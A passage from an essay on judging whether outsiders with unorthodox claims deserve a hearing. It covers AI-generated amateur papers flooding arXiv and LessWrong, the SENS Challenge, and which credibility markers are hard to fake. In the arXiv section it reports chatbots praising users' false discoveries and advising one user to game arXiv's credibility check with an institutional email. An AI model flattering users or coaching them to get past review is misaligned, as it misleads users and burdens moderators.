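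The other problem is that cranks can read a published list of markers and imitate them. If they show each marker four times in ten, each likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and all four markers together raise the chance that someone is a pioneer only from 0.1% to 0.24%. Fringe authors already exchange advice on getting past editors, such as leaving out all-caps text and conspiracy theories and never writing "free energy".

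Some imitation is harmless or even good. A crank who imitates serious outsiders so thoroughly that he drops refuted claims is no longer a crank. But most people will copy whatever is easiest, such as writing "I welcome criticism".

### Amateur theories written with AI

An amateur can now use a large language model to produce a respectable-looking physics paper in minutes instead of months. Singh (2025) describes how Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, discovered this when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv, although neither of them had supplied any technical content. It also advised registering with an institutional email address, because arXiv treated one as a sign of credibility.

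Moderators used to reject many papers at a glance, such as those that declared Einstein wrong and showed no knowledge of the evidence for his theories. Ginsparg says that the abstract and even individual paragraphs may now look reasonable, and only a reader who follows the argument will notice that whole steps are missing. ArXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, and its rejection rate had climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg attributes the surge mainly to new submitters. Some were padding their CVs, and others sincerely believed in discoveries that a chatbot had praised.

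*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined complex prose, an old sign of quality, in papers from three preprint archives. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with AI help. The study was about prose, not the conduct of outsiders, but it shows that a useful sign can reverse within a few years.

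ArXiv has tightened its rules several times. In October 2025 it stopped posting computer science reviews and position papers, which 404 Media calls the academic equivalent of opinion pieces, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Since 21 January 2026, according to arXiv's *latest news* page, an institutional email address no longer counts as an endorsement, and newcomers need an established author in their field to vouch for them.

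In May 2026 arXiv clarified that it would suspend authors for a year if a paper contained clear proof that they had not checked a chatbot's work. 404 Media lists invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot as examples of such proof. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that new detection tools are useful only for a short time, because AI improves and users react to whatever arXiv does.

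The suspensions will mostly catch careless people, since a crank can avoid one by looking up his references. The endorsement rule is harder to evade, but it makes newcomers depend even more on whom they know.

Smaller archives have the same trouble. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineers, complained of submissions from "independent researchers" who might not be real people, and of volunteers burning out. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science archive SocArXiv, reports that the archive rejected most papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025, including theories about AI's future. An unaffiliated author with an early warning about advanced AI would have struggled to get a paper accepted under these rules, however good the argument.

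LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, now has to turn away many outsiders itself. In *Raemon's Shortform*, the moderator Raemon estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day wrote posts claiming to have discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a language model. At that rate, the site would receive as many such posts in one or two months as the Göttingen academy received attempted proofs of Fermat's theorem in the first year of its prize.

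The site's *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text. In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced that all authors must put such text in labelled blocks and the site would automatically reject posts that scored too high on an AI detector. The moderators want readers to be able to assume that a person believes what a post says. One commenter called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", which AI greatly reduces. Some established users objected that they dictated their posts, had AI tidy them up and stood by every word. A moderator replied that even experienced users were surprisingly bad at judging whether they did stand by every word.

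*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), also on LessWrong, advises the amateurs themselves to show their idea to a different AI model with no memory of earlier conversations, without saying whose idea it is, and to decide beforehand how much its answer will count. It then tells them to turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis and register a prediction before testing it. It recommends writing to scientists only after that, briefly and without boasting.

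This is good advice, and eggsyntax adds that AI help alone is no reason to dismiss an idea. But the politeness and brevity are much easier to copy than the experiment. The fresh model is also less useful on an unowned question, because it has little expert literature to compare the idea with.

A commenter under eggsyntax's post recognised his own project in its list of warning signs and felt crushed. He wrote to experts and never heard back. He supposed they were "swamped by loads of nonsense that looks like mine", and decided to write a paper for peer review because reviewers would have to evaluate it. His project may well have been wrong, but the experts would not have replied even if it had been right.

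His experience suggests a second way AI makes a listener's job harder. If AI multiplies the number of wrong outsiders by ten and adds no right ones, the base rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. Four independent markers with likelihood ratios of 5 each would then give only about a 6% chance that an outsider is right. AI presumably helps some serious outsiders too, so the real fall may be smaller.

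### Proofs that don't need a trustworthy author

In mathematics, a listener can sometimes use a proof assistant to judge a proof without considering who wrote it. This program checks every step against a small set of logical rules. The author has to write the proof in the program's own language, which can take far longer than writing it for people.

In 2024 an online group that included many amateurs proved that a certain kind of very simple computer, with five internal states, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps if it stops at all. The contributor who finished the machine-checked proof used the pseudonym mxdys. Nobody needed to know mxdys's real name, or whether mxdys was polite or had a degree, to check the proof.

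People still have to check that the statement in the program's language means what the author claims. A crank could prove something trivial and announce that it was Fermat's theorem. But checking the statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof. If proof assistants had existed in 1908, the Göttingen academy could have asked for entries in that form and avoided most of the three metres of correspondence, and Heegner might have lived to see mathematicians accept his solution.

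Nothing like this exists for the claim that advanced AI would probably cause a catastrophe. A proof assistant could check whether the conclusion follows from stated premises, but not whether those premises are true. Critics such as Hanson and LeCun mostly dispute the premises, which concern machines that nobody has built.

Aubrey de Grey has made claims of both kinds. In 2018, as an amateur mathematician, he proved that it takes at least five colours to paint an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians had known since about 1950 that it took at least four, but had not improved on that. His proof depended on a network of 1,581 points, and others soon confirmed it by computer. His claims about ageing have been much harder to settle.

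### The SENS Challenge

De Grey trained as a computer scientist and taught himself the biology of ageing. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), divides ageing into seven kinds of damage that build up in the body. He proposes to repair each kind without first understanding everything that causes it. According to Live Science, he claimed that people could eliminate the harmful effects of ageing within 25 years.

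In 2005 MIT's magazine Technology Review published a controversial profile of Aubrey de Grey. Its editor, Jason Pontin, then looked for a specialist to refute SENS, but by June he had not found one working scientist in the field who would do it, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. This silence was hard to interpret, because the specialists might have had no answer or might have thought SENS was not worth their time.

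In July Pontin offered $20,000 to find out. Entrants had to be molecular biologists who had published on ageing, and they had to show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine put up half of the money, and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, put up the rest. De Grey was therefore helping to pay for a refutation of his own work, as Mathulon had offered to do for his squaring of the circle. Critiques could be any length if they had a 750-word abstract, according to *$20,000 SENS Challenge Update* (2005) on Fight Aging!, a blog that supported de Grey.

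The magazine chose five judges: the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the physicist and physician Anita Goel, the physician Vikram Kumar, Microsoft's former chief technologist Nathan Myhrvold, and Craig Venter, who had led a private effort to sequence the human genome. None specialised in ageing, so although they had more scientific training than Goldman's novice, they still had to judge between people who knew the subject better than they did. Three submissions qualified. The magazine published them with de Grey's replies and the challengers' answers, so the judges and the public could read the same exchange.

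In July 2006 the judges decided that nobody had won. *SENS survives Pontin's challenge* (2006) quotes their reasoning. They said that the conventional wisdom is usually correct and most radical ideas are wrong, but that scientists should consider new proposals fairly because the few that turn out to be true are often the most important. Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result* quotes Venter's shorter explanation that the best of the critics had not shown that SENS was unworthy of discussion, but that its supporters "have not made a compelling case for it".

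Both sides found something to celebrate. The title of another blog post, *SENS Withstands Three Challenges* (2006), makes the result sound like a victory for de Grey. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, de Grey emphasised how eminent the judges and the losing challengers were. Pontin still gave the magazine's $10,000 to one group of challengers, the geneticist Preston Estep and his colleagues, who donated it to ageing research.

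Estep did not accept the verdict. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), he argued that no clear line divides science from pseudoscience, but that pseudoscience has general features that non-specialists can recognise, and that SENS had many of them. He also pointed out that all of the challengers had accused de Grey of deception or misrepresentation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because only people who already opposed SENS had much reason to enter. But misrepresentation is a serious charge, and a reader could test it by comparing a study that de Grey cited with his description of it.

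The verdict left open whether SENS would work. The burden of proof was on the challengers, so any doubt the judges had favored de Grey. Judges who gave SENS a 2% chance of success could honestly have voted the same way. Venter's remark suggests that de Grey would have lost if he had needed to persuade them that SENS would probably work.

The verdict also did not distinguish between the parts of the plan. One part was to remove worn-out cells that have stopped dividing but don't die. Biologists had studied these cells for decades before de Grey wrote about them, and researchers at the Mayo Clinic later found that removing them kept mice healthier for longer. That result supports one of the plan's seven repairs, and only in mice.

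The challenge was still a useful test of who deserves a hearing. Hamilton could have won the prize against James Smith with a single short proof. The test excludes claims that someone can already refute, but not claims that are merely unproven.

### Five cases on four markers

The historical cases can be scored roughly on the markers, but anyone scoring them now already knows how most of the claims turned out.

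| | Engagement with critics | Checkable numbers | Track record | Mainstream recruits | The claim today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Good | Good, though his rate was far too high | Good in meteorology, none in geology | A respected minority of geologists | Right that continents move |
| Velikovsky | Plentiful but poor | Poor | Two striking successes, many failures | Almost none | Wrong |
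| Callendar | Fair | Very good | Looked doubtful by 1960 | Few before the 1950s | Right that carbon dioxide warms the Earth |
| Cold fusion | Poor at sharing methods | Good | Excellent in chemistry | A few famous ones | Probably wrong |
| De Grey | Extensive, but critics dispute its honesty | Dates, with few early tests | Too early to judge on ageing | Some, despite strong opposition | Undecided |

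Recruitment of eminent supporters would have done little to distinguish Wegener's claim from cold fusion. Wegener won over some respected geologists in his lifetime, such as Alexander du Toit and Arthur Holmes, and cold fusion soon had Schwinger's support. Most experts in both fields were unpersuaded. Cold fusion also had impressive laboratory measurements of heat, but the missing neutrons counted heavily against it.

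In the early 1960s, someone who compared only track records would have wrongly preferred Velikovsky to Callendar. Velikovsky thought Venus was a recent comet, but astronomers had confirmed his predictions that it would be hot and that Jupiter would give off radio waves. In 1962 a physicist and an astronomer wrote to *Science* asking that he get credit for these predictions, although they disagreed with his theory. Meanwhile, the warming that Callendar had measured had stopped in the 1940s, and it did not clearly resume until the 1970s.

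In this table, engagement separates pioneers from cranks better, and so do numbers if a listener asks how they were derived. Velikovsky gave no calculation of Venus's temperature from his comet hypothesis, so the planet's heat was weak evidence for it. But we can't estimate a likelihood ratio from five cases that are famous partly because of how they ended.

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures how well these markers separate outsiders who are right from those who are wrong. Such a study would need a large collection of claims, including forgotten ones, and scorers who didn't know the outcomes. LessWrong keeps a public page of the posts it rejects, so researchers could start there. They might have to wait decades to learn which claims about neglected questions were right.

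### Which marker is hardest to fake

A track record is the hardest of the four markers to fake, if somebody else kept a complete and dated record of the forecasts, because nobody can then change what they predicted years ago. A chatbot can quickly write courteous replies to every critic, concede a minor point, and fill a paper with equations. Recruits are harder to fake than courtesy or equations because another person has to risk their reputation, but friendship, money or a grievance can persuade people to do that.

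A track record is easy to fake if the failed forecasts can be hidden. In an old swindle, a man writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share price will rise and half that it will fall. He then writes again only to those who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, one person has seen him get ten forecasts right in a row and may be ready to trust him with their savings. A crank with a chatbot and a few hundred anonymous accounts could do much the same with forecasts about science. Registering every forecast in public under one name prevents this.

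The track record also has to be in a closely related subject. Otherwise, Pauling's work in chemistry would count as support for his claims about vitamins. On an unowned question, few closely related forecasts have already come due, and a serious newcomer may have none. He can start by making small forecasts, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did about the Mathematical Olympiad, but their bet took almost four years to settle and changed the odds between them by only a factor of two.
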